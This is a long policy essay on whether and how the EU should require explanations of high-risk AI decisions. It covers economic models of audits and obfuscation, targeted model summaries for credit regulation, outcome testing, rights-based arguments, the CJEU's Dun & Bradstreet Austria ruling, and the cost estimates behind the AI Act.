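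So the 2022 paper supports a mandate for partial explanation more than its title suggests. The published version, by Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2025), models a regulator who maximises only consumers' benefits, and it favours flexible rules over both full transparency and no regulation. Malik's reason, quoted by Davis in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, is that customers may prefer incomplete explanations if these lead firms to offer better products. A ministry that cares about profits as well as consumers could therefore reach a different conclusion.

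We can learn little about most high-risk systems from either version. In the 2022 model everyone buys from one firm or the other, so nobody is refused, as the woman who applied for a bank loan was. People value explanations as they might value good service, but never use them to correct mistakes, though correcting mistakes may be the main benefit of a mandate. The model also leaves out the cost of explaining and any loss of accuracy, which may be the main drawbacks. It fits people shopping for insurance fairly well, but a patient in an emergency department can't choose a hospital by how it explains its triage scores.

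*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows that partial explanations can also lead people to misread a model and act against their own interests. A borrower, for example, might try to fix two problems when fixing one would be enough. But full explanations may not be available. According to *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), regulators must either limit how complex models can be or accept that humans won't fully understand them. A workable rule would state the purpose of an explanation, the inputs it covers and how much error it may contain.

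Competition may depend on a disclosure rule. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes an experiment on markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with medical treatment or car repairs. When the rules made an AI system's objective visible, sellers who set it to consider the customer's interests attracted more customers and earned more than selfish rivals. Without transparency rules, they had no such advantage. This supports a mandate to disclose an AI system's objective, which is much narrower than a duty to explain each decision.

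Optional explanations also let users choose to stay uninformed. According to a summary of research titled *Preference for explainable AI*, users can take a model's prediction and avoid learning whether it relied on a protected characteristic such as race. If the user is a loan officer, that choice may harm an applicant who had no say in it.

### Audits and the incentive to hide

A mandate changes behaviour only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) compares the best opaque model for choosing who gets a discount with the best rule that staff could state in one sentence. The data came from an experiment in which a retailer randomly chose which of 176,961 households to mail a $10 discount. The one-sentence rule earned 23 cents less per customer, a loss of 7.5%. A retailer with 10 million customers would lose $2.3 million a month. A $20 million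 fine with a 10% chance of enforcement costs $2 million on average, so the retailer might prefer to break the mandate.

That comparison depends on how often the regulator checks. If the 10% chance applied to a whole year, the fine would have to be about $276 million to make a year of compliance worthwhile. The discount is only an illustration, since such a minor decision probably falls outside both the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and Article 86 of the AI Act.

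Supporters of audits would spend the enforcement effort on finding harm directly. A regulator would look for discrimination or other misconduct and fine the firms responsible, leaving them to decide how explainable their systems need to be. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, modelled how firms would respond. In their model an algorithm may do something harmful without its owner's knowledge. The firm chooses how explainable to make it (*x*) and how likely it is to be free of misconduct (*p*), so as to minimise

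*C*(*x*) + *Ψ*(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *η*(*x*) × *F*

*C* is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would be without regulation. *Ψ* is the cost of the firm's own checks. The rest is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, the chance of an audit (*m*), the chance that an audit detects the misconduct (*η*), and the fine (*F*).

Explainability makes a firm's own checks cheaper, but it may also help an auditor find what those checks missed. Suppose a lender's checks leave a 20% chance that its model discriminates unlawfully, the regulator audits a quarter of lenders, and the fine is €10 million. If an audit detects discrimination 40% of the time in an opaque model and 80% of the time in an explainable one, the expected fine is €0.2 million for the opaque model (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 × €10 million) and €0.4 million for the explainable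 one. The lender benefits from explainability only if it saves more than €0.2 million elsewhere, mainly through cheaper checks. If it saves less, the lender may even pay to make its model harder to understand, which Lambin and Raizonville call obfuscation.

If explainability doesn't help the auditor, this problem disappears and audits always encourage investing in explainability. At the other extreme, if an auditor can detect nothing in the models firms already use, audits change nothing, and firms invest in neither explainability nor compliance.

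Making firms reveal how explainable their algorithms are can help or hurt. A firm that has invested in explainability has probably checked its model well, so the regulator can safely audit it less often, which rewards the investment. But the regulator may audit such firms more often, because audits of them are more likely to succeed. If it doubled the audit rate for lenders with explainable algorithms in the example, their expected fine would rise to €0.8 million. Lambin and Raizonville find that this "regulatory opportunism" does the most damage when fines are small and explainability helps the auditor much more than it helps the firm.

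They suggest that regulators in this position consider a minimum standard of explainability, or not auditing at all. A regulator could also commit in advance not to single out explainable firms. The published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), repeats the warning that audits can lead to more opaque algorithms.

The result depends on the regulator having to prove misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville note that firms would have a much stronger incentive to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence. Article 16 of the AI Act goes some way towards this, since it will require providers of high-risk systems to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks. A provider who can't explain its own system may find that difficult, so obfuscation looks less attractive under the Act than in the model. In the model, audits also never convict an innocent firm, but an auditor who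 relies on noisy statistics sometimes will.

### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who can't understand a whole model may still be able to control the part that matters. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) considers a lender that can build any model and a regulator that sees only a summary of how the model uses a few variables. The regulator dictates how the model uses those variables and leaves the rest to the lender.

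The usefulness of a model summary to a regulator depends on which variables it covers. Suppose a hiring model uses degrees and gaps in employment, and gaps are more common among women. A summary that covers only degrees leaves the employer free to penalise gaps. Most explanation tools report the variables that best summarise the model's overall behaviour. For lending, Blattner and colleagues prove that a regulator should instead choose the variables that best capture where its aims differ from the lender's. A regulator worried about racial disparities should choose those that best predict race, even if others better predict repayment.

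They tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each. A simple, fully transparent model used five variables. The complex models used all 518, and the regulator controlled how they used five of them. Each model approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The table compares gaps between non-minority and minority borrowers, in percentage points:

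| Credit model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average predicted repayment | Increase in prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no oversight | 4.5 | 10.1 | – |
| Simple, as the lender prefers | 1.8 | 6.2 | 18% |
| Simple, as the regulator prefers | 1.0 | 3.5 | 22% |
| Complex, with a general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 10% |
| Complex, with a targeted summary | About 0 | 4.0 | 10% |

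The targeted summary almost eliminated the approval gap, and the model still predicted repayment better than either simple model. But the gap in predicted repayment was slightly larger than under the regulator's preferred simple model. A lender that also used these predictions to set interest rates might still charge minority borrowers more.

Blattner and colleagues also worked out that a regulator should prefer simple models if its disagreement with the lender is harder to summarise than the regulator's ideal model. That could happen if the two disagreed about almost everything, but a bank and its supervisor usually both want to predict defaults accurately.

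Their regulator knows what it is worried about and has good data on applicants, including a guess at each person's race from their name and address. A banking supervisor looking for a known form of discrimination might know nearly this much, but a new authority overseeing hiring software might not. A targeted summary is also unlikely to reveal a problem that nobody has thought of.

*Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxation when people delegate tasks to AI agents, concludes that a few carefully chosen audit statistics can reveal more than a long technical report. The same may be true of disclosures under Article 13, which suggests asking what a long manual would let anyone check. Audits based on such statistics still require an explanation, but it goes to the regulator instead of the applicant.

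### Judging systems by their results

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations, on the other hand, have led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long performed drastic mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. Researchers who expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer had to stop a trial early because people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates than those taking a placebo.

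Supporters of outcome tests would require an AI developer to show that its system makes fewer serious errors than the alternatives in settings like those where it will be used, and to keep measuring errors after deployment. If an opaque system misses 40 dangerous cases in 10,000 and an explainable one misses 60, requiring the explainable one means 20 more missed cases, which regulators would have to justify in the impact analysis.

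*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are too unreliable to support decisions about individual patients. It recommends thorough validation, including on data from outside the hospital that developed the system, and cautions against making explainability a requirement. *To explain or not to explain?* notes that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

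The comparison with drugs has limits, because a drug trial tests what happens when doctors act differently, and a test of predictions on old records does not. A well-known model from the 1990s predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and rated those who also had asthma as low-risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A test on past records would have confirmed the prediction, yet a hospital that used it to send asthmatic patients home could have killed some of them. Researchers found the problem by looking at what the model had learned. A trial of using the model to decide admissions might have found it too, but only after patients had come to harm.

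Outcome tests can also miss failures in rare cases. In a test on 10,000 patients, about ten will have a condition that affects one person in 1,000. If the system gets all ten wrong, its overall error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. A test of 3,000 cases with no serious failures shows with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

A model that passed its test can perform worse as a hospital's patients, scanners and procedures change, whereas a drug such as aspirin stays the same. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes this problem and unequal performance between groups of patients. It doesn't present explanations as the solution, because those available for cancer images are often unstable and may not reflect what the model did. Regular retesting seems a more dependable way to deal with changed conditions,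 provided that someone pays for it.

Outside medicine, regulators may learn outcomes late or never. Blattner and colleagues counted defaults over 24 months, so a regulator who waited for the same evidence would not learn that a credit model was bad until two years after people began borrowing. They point out that the regulator would also struggle to tell a bad model from bad luck, such as a recession, and that firms fined for bad luck may become too cautious. Nobody finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid, so a lender can mistakenly refuse thousands of people and still have a low default rate.

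Outcome tests suit high-risk systems whose errors soon become visible whatever the system decides. Systems that read medical scans come fairly close to meeting this condition, because a later biopsy or a second reader can reveal a missed tumour. Hiring systems are a poor fit, because the employer never sees how rejected candidates would have performed.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to the argument from accuracy in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Patients benefit from an accurate system only if doctors use it and interpret its output well, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could save more lives. A trial that measured patients' health instead of the model's accuracy would include any such benefit, so properly designed outcome tests could favour explainable systems in some hospitals.

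A good average also doesn't help a person whose own case was decided wrongly. If a benefits office's system decides 99.5% of 200,000 claims correctly, 1,000 people still get a wrong decision, and none of them can learn from the test result that theirs was wrong. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, distinguishes explanations, which help people understand a system, from ways to challenge its decisions. Someone could appeal without an explanation, but would have to guess what to argue. *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* argues more broadly that performance figures can't by themselves establish that an AI system used in health care is fair or reliable.

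### Combining the alternatives

In the invented country from earlier, explanations that gave the main reasons and the bank's figures corrected 500 of 3,000 mistaken refusals a year, and each correction was worth €2,000. Suppose that 2,000 of the 3,000 come from wrong facts in applicants' files and 1,000 from faults in the banks' models. An annual audit of every model costs €0.6 million and prevents 600 of the refusals caused by faulty models, but none caused by wrong facts.

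| Policy | Refusals corrected or prevented | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | 500 | €1.0m | €0.5m | €0.5m |
| Audits only | 600 | €1.2m | €0.6m | €0.6m |
| Both | 1,000 | €2.0m | €1.1m | €0.9m |

The last row assumes that explanations still correct one in six of the remaining mistakes, or 400 of 2,400. If the ministry can choose only one measure, audits are better than explanations, but using both is better still. Explanations add a net €0.3 million when audits are in place, compared with €0.5 million without them, because audits already prevent some of the mistakes that explanations would have caught. If explanations cost €0.9 million instead of €0.5 million, the ministry should use audits alone.

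## The case for explanation as a right that a cost-benefit test should not decide

On those last figures, explanations cost the invented country €0.9 million a year with audits in place and bring benefits of €0.8 million, so dropping them would leave it €0.1 million a year better off. Its lenders refuse 100,000 applications a year, so the gain is €1 per refusal, and in exchange lenders would stop telling applicants why they were refused. Some philosophers and lawyers think the ministry was wrong to apply a cost-benefit test at all. In their view, a lender owes applicants its reasons, however few mistakes those reasons reveal.

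Margot Kaminski, an American law professor who has written about the GDPR, separates three concerns behind laws on automated decisions. Explanations can help people find errors and bias. They also protect dignity, since an institution that sorts people by statistical profile and never lets them respond treats them as objects. And they make those with power over others show that their reasons are legitimate. The ministry counted only corrected refusals, so its total leaves out an applicant who reads her explanation and finds nothing wrong with it, although the bank has treated her with respect and justified its decision.

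A broader objection to the ministry's method comes from environmental law. In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling argued that cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when it prices lives, health and nature by what people would pay for them. They preferred laws that set a protective goal and require the best measures industry can feasibly take. An explanation duty on that model would require a bank to give the best explanation it feasibly could, without anyone having to estimate what the explanation was worth. But Ackerman and Heinzerling were writing about rules that prevent deaths. A bank's failure to explain a decision is much less serious, and it isn't obvious that it deserves the same treatment.

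### What the right protects

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that explanation deserves at least the status of a right. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important, widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose a burden that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

She calls the interest informed self-advocacy. People need some say in the rules that govern them, a chance to adjust their behaviour to meet those rules, and a way to challenge decisions that break them. They can't do any of this without knowing the rules. The argument covers institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that control something they need, such as credit. It doesn't support a right to an explanation of a film suggestion.

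Vredenburgh's right excludes explanations that nobody could understand or use, so she doesn't claim that reasons matter whatever they achieve. But correcting errors is only one of the uses she has in mind. A woman who was correctly refused credit can still learn that the bank counts missed payments against applicants, and start paying on time.

Supporters of audits might say that people need evidence of unfairness, which is cheaper to produce than explanations. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the test might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they could learn that a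 personality test or a credit score had kept them from getting a job and still not know whether that was objectionable, because nobody had told them what the employer thought it measured. Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to state the rule and the main reasons for having it. This goes further than Regulation B, which doesn't require a lender to say why a factor counts.

A general explanation of how a system works can sometimes be enough for people to challenge its decisions. An Australian welfare system looked for overpaid benefits by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who made A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she rightly claimed benefits, and the system would send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised this method,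 people could challenge their notices without knowing more about how the system had handled their own case.

Vredenburgh would also provide free experts to help people use what they learn. She quotes a state senator on Indiana's automated benefits system, which sent people notices reading "failure to cooperate". Before automation, claimants could call a caseworker and find out which signature was missing. This help may well be the expensive part of her proposal, just as calls with loan officers were the expensive part in the invented country. Vredenburgh expects the experts to save some money too, because someone who hears many complaints can spot a pattern without investigating each one separately. She would also let AI systems do part of the job.

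Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), however, argue in *No right to an explanation* that no such right exists in most cases, or for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to reasons for a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to a more general account, and a right that rests on the duty to justify public power. According to a summary by MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated, they find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted (*Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*). They accept that explanations sometimes matter. Vredenburgh's own treatment of hiring gives their position some support. She accepts a process, fairly close to an audit, in which an employer has to justify its methods only after a suspicious statistical pattern appears, such as hiring 50% of male applicants and 30% of female ones.

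### A €10 phone contract

The GDPR had already put something like a right to explanation into law, so European judges had to decide what the right contains, not whether it exists in morality. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK, because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had judged by automated means that she couldn't afford it.

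CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from saying more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In 2019 the Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so, saying CK had received enough information.

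A second Austrian court then appointed an expert to determine how much information would be enough. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check the explanation, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced under the same rule over a year. The Austrian court asked the EU's court whether the GDPR required all this.

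The Court ruled in February 2025 that CK could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation had to be concise and intelligible. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how, so that she could give her view and contest the decision. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the real profile differed from the flattering one she had received, the company had to explain the difference.

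The words "actually applied" could be a problem for post hoc explanations. If a separate method reports two penalties where the model applied one, the lender has sent an explanation that is clear but wrong. The Court didn't discuss such methods or say how close an approximation must be, so companies that rely on them take some legal risk.

The Court held that a company can't refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret, but the customer isn't automatically entitled to see everything. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much she receives. The Court relied on the GDPR, which says that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced proportionately against other rights. Because this balancing must happen case by case, the Court held that Austria couldn't keep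 a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

The Court didn't compare the cost of explaining with the value of a €10 phone contract. An impact analysis would have started there.

### Proportionality and net benefit

Judges who apply a proportionality test to a duty usually ask whether it serves a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less burdensome would achieve it equally well, and whether the burden is excessive for what the duty achieves. They don't have to calculate whether the total benefits exceed the total costs.

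Suppose a scoring company that refuses to explain itself to people like CK had to do so. With invented figures, it would receive 1,000 requests a year and spend €60 of staff time answering each, or €60,000 in total. The explanations would lead to 40 people getting a wrong refusal reversed, which is worth €300 to each of them, or €12,000 in total. The duty to explain would therefore fail the net-benefit test by €48,000.

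A duty to explain would probably pass a proportionality test. Its aim is to let people contest decisions about them, and explanations help them do that. An annual audit for €20,000 might well prevent more wrong refusals, but it isn't a substitute because it wouldn't tell any individual customer what to contest. For a company with revenue of €20 million, the duty costs 0.3% of revenue, which few judges would call excessive.

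The tests give different results partly because they count different people. All 1,000 customers gain the ability to contest the decision, while only 40 gain €300. The tests also set different thresholds, since a burden can be larger than the measured gain without being excessive. An economist could try to reconcile them by putting a monetary value on the ability to contest. The duty would break even if that ability were worth €48 per request, but people who consider it a right would say that nobody should have to show it is worth that much.

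Proportionality still limits what a company has to provide. A duty to send every customer the full formula and a year of other people's scores might well be disproportionate, because a short explanation of the procedure would let customers contest decisions without exposing trade secrets or anyone else's data.

One weakness of the test is that it sets no numerical threshold for "excessive", so two reasonable judges could disagree about a burden of 3% of revenue. A judge also hears from the claimant but not from the people who would have benefited if the company had spent the €60,000 on audits. Net-benefit analysis handles this second problem much better, if its figures are reliable.

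### What cost may decide

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, probably the best-known defender of cost-benefit analysis, argued with Stephen Holmes in *The Cost of Rights* (1999) that every legal right takes public money to enforce, so governments have to decide how much of each to provide. The same reasoning applies to explanations. Calling them a right doesn't settle whether a bank has two days or thirty to reply, whether it must give the figures it used, or whether the applicant can speak to a person. Each of these choices has a cost, and an official who refuses to compare costs and benefits still has to make them, but with less information.

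Vredenburgh accepts much of this. She considers a dilemma in which simple explanations cost little but don't help, while explanations tailored to each person help but cost too much. She responds by letting cost affect what the right requires. Decision-makers would owe a high-level description of their rules, and experts would help people apply it free of charge. Cost could then determine which form of explanation is owed, but it couldn't remove the right where an affordable form exists.

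Suppose that an applicant in the invented country can contest a refusal once she has the main reasons and the bank's figures. The ministry can then drop the phone call, because it costs five times its benefits and she can manage without it. It should keep the main reasons and the figures, even though they cost €0.9 million a year and bring €0.8 million in benefits. If someone finds a way to provide them for €0.6 million, the ministry should switch to it. Supporters of a net-benefit test would agree with nearly all of this. The two sides disagree only when the cheapest adequate explanation still costs more than its benefits, and in this example the difference is €0.1 million a year.

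Vredenburgh's idea of tolerable cost also explains why she wouldn't let that €0.1 million decide the matter. She compares the complaints each person could make rather than the totals. If lenders recovered the €0.9 million from 300,000 borrowers, each would pay €3 more a year. Each would have a weaker complaint than a woman who lost a loan because of a wrong salary in her file and can't find out why.

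This works less well when the burden falls on a few people. Suppose a lender has to replace an accurate opaque model with a simpler one, which wrongly refuses 500 more applicants. Each of the 500 seems to have at least as strong a complaint as someone who got a decision without reasons. Vredenburgh recognises that complex models can distribute benefits more fairly, and would allow more abstract explanations for decisions that hand out benefits. But when a high-stakes decision imposes harms or withholds entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. She treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses American law, so her account might forbid some lending models.

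Vredenburgh also calls explanations of algorithms "possible and cheap", but her evidence is thin. She points to existing duties in British employment guidance and American credit law, which show that organisations can bear the cost but not that it is low. Her technical examples include fitting a simpler model to imitate a complex one, and the imitation can be wrong about the case being explained. She concedes that requiring explanations is sometimes intolerably costly. One reason is that other protections may be too weak for an explanation to do any good. If a benefits office allows no appeals, for example, explaining a rejection to a claimant can't get it overturned.

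### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The part of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 that amends the AI Act became law this summer. The other part would change the GDPR, including Article 22, which allows a company to make a significant decision purely by automated means if this is necessary for a contract. Some companies had held back because a human could also have made the decision, so automation might not count as necessary. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) explains that the amendment would remove this doubt. For example, a phone operator could automate its credit checks even if its staff could do them.

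The Commission would leave unchanged the other grounds for automated decisions, the limits on using sensitive data, and the safeguards for the individual, including human review. The amendment to Article 22 also would not change the right to an explanation that CK relied on, which comes from Article 15. That right covers purely automated decisions, and companies would make more of them, so more people might acquire it. But fewer people would have a human look at their case before the decision.

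A separate change could affect CK's right more directly. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. It also proposed making it easier to prove that a request is excessive. A company might try to use these changes against a customer who wanted an explanation mainly to win a contract dispute. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, focuses instead on abusive intention, which the company would have to demonstrate. One of its examples is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

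The Commission admitted that it couldn't give precise figures for what its GDPR amendments would save, and described the gains in words. It also maintained that the amendments would not harm fundamental rights. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* objects that the package had no comprehensive impact assessment. It considers this a particular problem where the changes could weaken existing rights, and says it leaves them open to legal challenge. Supporters of a cost-benefit test and those who treat explanation as a right both have grounds for complaint, since the Commission neither calculated a net benefit nor examined in depth what people might lose.

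The amendment to Article 22 may not survive. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise text, from February, appeared to have dropped it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes that position on personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22, so we can't assume that the February deletion held. Negotiations between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament has settled its own position. Until they finish, the GDPR applies as the Court interpreted it in CK's case.

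## What explanations cost in the European Union's estimates

The Commission had a more precise estimate when it first proposed the AI Act. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which it commissioned from the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, estimated that providers would spend €3,627 on supplying information about each high-risk system. That estimate covers less than an explanation duty would require.

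### From minutes to euros

CEPS and its partners used the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies the time a task takes by the hourly wage and the number of times the task is done. For example, a lender that gets 600 requests for explanations a year, spends 45 minutes on each and pays its staff €32 an hour would spend 0.75 × 32 × 600 = €14,400 a year. Anyone who doubts the result can challenge each of the three numbers separately.

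The researchers took their time estimates from tables that the German government uses, which assign standard minutes to tasks such as checking data or holding a meeting, based on difficulty. They used a wage of €32, the EU average in information and communication. Most experts at their workshop thought this too low for AI specialists, but the researchers kept it because the companies that objected came from richer countries.

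For providing information, the times were as follows (costs rounded):

| Task | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the provider, the system's purpose, what it optimises for and its limits | 200 | €107 |
| Describing conditions of use, accuracy and fairness | 635 | €339 |
| Describing risks to safety and fundamental rights | 1,505 | €803 |
| Writing instructions for use, including human oversight | 1,500 | €800 |
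| Stating whether people will be interacting with an AI system | 615 | €328 |
| Stating whether the system helps make decisions that significantly affect people | 545 | €291 |
| Answering queries | 1,800 | €960 |
| Total | 6,800 | €3,627 |

In the original table, the heading of the queries column contains "per month", but the total includes the column's 1,800 minutes only once. If the provider spends 30 hours on queries every month, the year's work is 5,000 + 12 × 1,800 = 26,600 minutes, which costs about €14,187, nearly four times the published figure.

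The researchers may instead have meant 1,800 minutes a year and mislabelled the column. They describe the total for all the Act's requirements as an annual cost, so including only one month of queries would be odd. Thirty hours a month seems plausible for a system with hundreds of business customers but far too much for one with three.

The wage has less effect on the estimate. Using the €40 an hour that the Commission applied to similar work in 2025 would raise the published figure to €4,533 and the figure under the monthly reading to €17,733.

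### What the €3,627 leaves out

The largest omission is probably the cost of redesign. The researchers noted that a provider might have to change its system to make it explainable, but they listed such changes in the table without a price. They said there was little academic literature on the subject and only companies in the market could verify the cost. If redesign added 5% to the cost of a €170,000 system, that would be €8,500, more than twice the whole estimate for information.

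The bank with the points table would spend nothing on redesign, because anyone can already follow its model. A provider with a complex neural network might have to build and test an explanation tool, or replace the model. So the €3,627 is roughly what it costs to write the documents for a system the provider can already explain.

The €3,627 estimate for providing information also assumes that the provider has already done much of the underlying work to meet the Act's other requirements. The researchers left that work out to avoid counting it twice, which makes sense when adding up the cost of the whole Act, but it means the figure can't be used as the cost of an explanation duty on its own. For example, a provider has to measure its system's accuracy before stating it, but the estimate for robustness and accuracy covers that measurement, along with the time needed to explain the accuracy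 measure to laypeople.

The estimate, which covers documentation, also leaves out explanations of individual decisions, whose cost grows with every request. The researchers' list of possible obligations included explaining a decision to an affected person on request and giving that person a log of how the system had handled the case, but the table has no column for either. The queries it counts are part of customer care after a sale, so they come mainly from businesses that bought the system. The Commission's 2021 proposal gave affected people no right to an explanation. Legislators added that right later, in what became Article 86.

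The table also mentions legal advice, again without a price. Aimperia's *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, a sales page for compliance software, puts a legal audit at €10,000 to €50,000. A company selling a cheaper substitute has an incentive to quote a high price, but adding even a third of its lowest figure would nearly double the €3,627.

### How €29,277 became €6,000 to €7,000

CEPS and its partners estimated the cost of five requirements, including providing information. The other four were training data (€2,763), documentation and record-keeping (€4,390), human oversight (€7,764), and robustness and accuracy (€10,733). All five together came to €29,277 a year for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost.

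The Commission used these estimates in its own impact assessment but reached a much lower total:

| Step | Cost left per system | Reason for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All five requirements | €29,277 | – |
| Remove robustness and accuracy | €18,544 | Companies must make sure their products work anyway |
| Remove human oversight | €10,780 | Mostly an operating cost of the system's user |
| Apply the business-as-usual factor | €6,000–7,000 | Companies would do about a third of the remaining work anyway |

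The last figure is 3.5% to 4.1% of €170,000, a share the Commission gave as roughly 4–5%. It applied that share to €65 billion, a high forecast of AI investment in 2025, and estimated that compliance would cost about €3 billion if the Act covered every AI system. It expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, so it put the Act's total compliance cost at €100 million to €500 million a year.

The Commission listed the cost of human oversight separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year per system, and left it out of the €100 million to €500 million estimate. That makes sense if the estimate covers only what providers pay, but less sense if it covers the cost to society, since someone still has to do the overseeing.

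The €170,000 is also a rough figure. The researchers took it from websites that quote prices for custom AI, ranging from about €5,000 to €250,000. They considered the exact value unimportant because they were estimating compliance costs as a share of development cost. That works if compliance costs scale with the price of the system, but writing instructions for a €5,000 system doesn't take one thirty-fourth of the time it takes for a €170,000 system. If writing them cost the full €3,627, it would add 73% to the price of the €5,000 system and 2% to the price of the €170,000 one.

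### The business-as-usual factor

The business-as-usual factor is the share of an estimated compliance cost that firms would have paid even without the rule. Subtracting that share leaves the cost the rule adds.

CEPS and its partners used each industry's data intensity to estimate how much of the required work providers were already doing, which they didn't measure. They assumed that information technology, the most data-intensive industry, would avoid half of its compliance costs, and scaled the figure for other industries in proportion. Transport, with about 11% of the IT industry's data intensity, would avoid 5.6%. Data intensity might be a fair proxy for record-keeping, but it is a poor one for explanation, since a company can process large amounts of data without explaining any of it.

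The discount also varies by year, rising from an average of 9% in 2020 to 36% in 2025. It rises mostly because the researchers expected companies to become familiar with the new requirements after the law passed, which they assumed would be in 2022. Most of this "business as usual" is therefore a learning effect, not work companies would have done without the Act. An analysis should still count the fact that companies get faster at complying. With the 2020 discount of 9%, the Commission's €10,780 would fall only to about €9,800.

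The Commission may also have subtracted some of the same work twice. The researchers' 36% discount for work companies would do anyway applied to all five requirements together and came to €10,648 per system. The Commission had already removed robustness and accuracy, worth €10,733, for the same reason. That exceeded the whole discount, so if the researchers' average is right, the remaining €10,780 should not have been reduced. The Commission could reply that the average was a guess, and that companies probably do more of this work anyway than the researchers allowed. That may be true, but then the estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 needs its own evidence.

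Other assumptions probably made the estimate too high. The Commission argued that member states would have passed their own AI laws if the EU had done nothing. It said complying with several of them could have cost as much or more, but it didn't subtract those costs from its estimate. It also expected providers of high-risk systems to take more care than the average AI company, whatever the law required.

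### Why the reviewers first said no

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the Commission's impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal. It gave the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020, then a positive opinion in March 2021. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces both.

The Board had three main objections. The draft didn't make clear how the Act would fit with other AI initiatives, especially new rules on liability. It described the options mainly by their legal form, without explaining what each would require or why others were rejected. And it didn't show how large the costs were for regulated systems, or whether fixed costs might keep small companies out of the market. For an explanation duty, the second objection is as serious as the third, because an analyst can't compare a manual, a list of reasons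 and an audit if the options differ only in whether the rule is voluntary, sectoral or general.

The revised draft satisfied the Board on most points, but the Board still found that the report did not clearly justify its cost figures or give their sources. The Board asked for a discussion of where and why those figures differed from the support study's.

The draft's table of benefits lists fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable", which the draft defines as impossible to calculate. It lists greater trust and legal certainty as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that calculating them would require much more data or many assumptions. The entries for wider use of AI and for more beneficial applications are similar. The Commission therefore proposed the Act on the basis of benefits it had described only in words, against a cost of up to €500 million a year.

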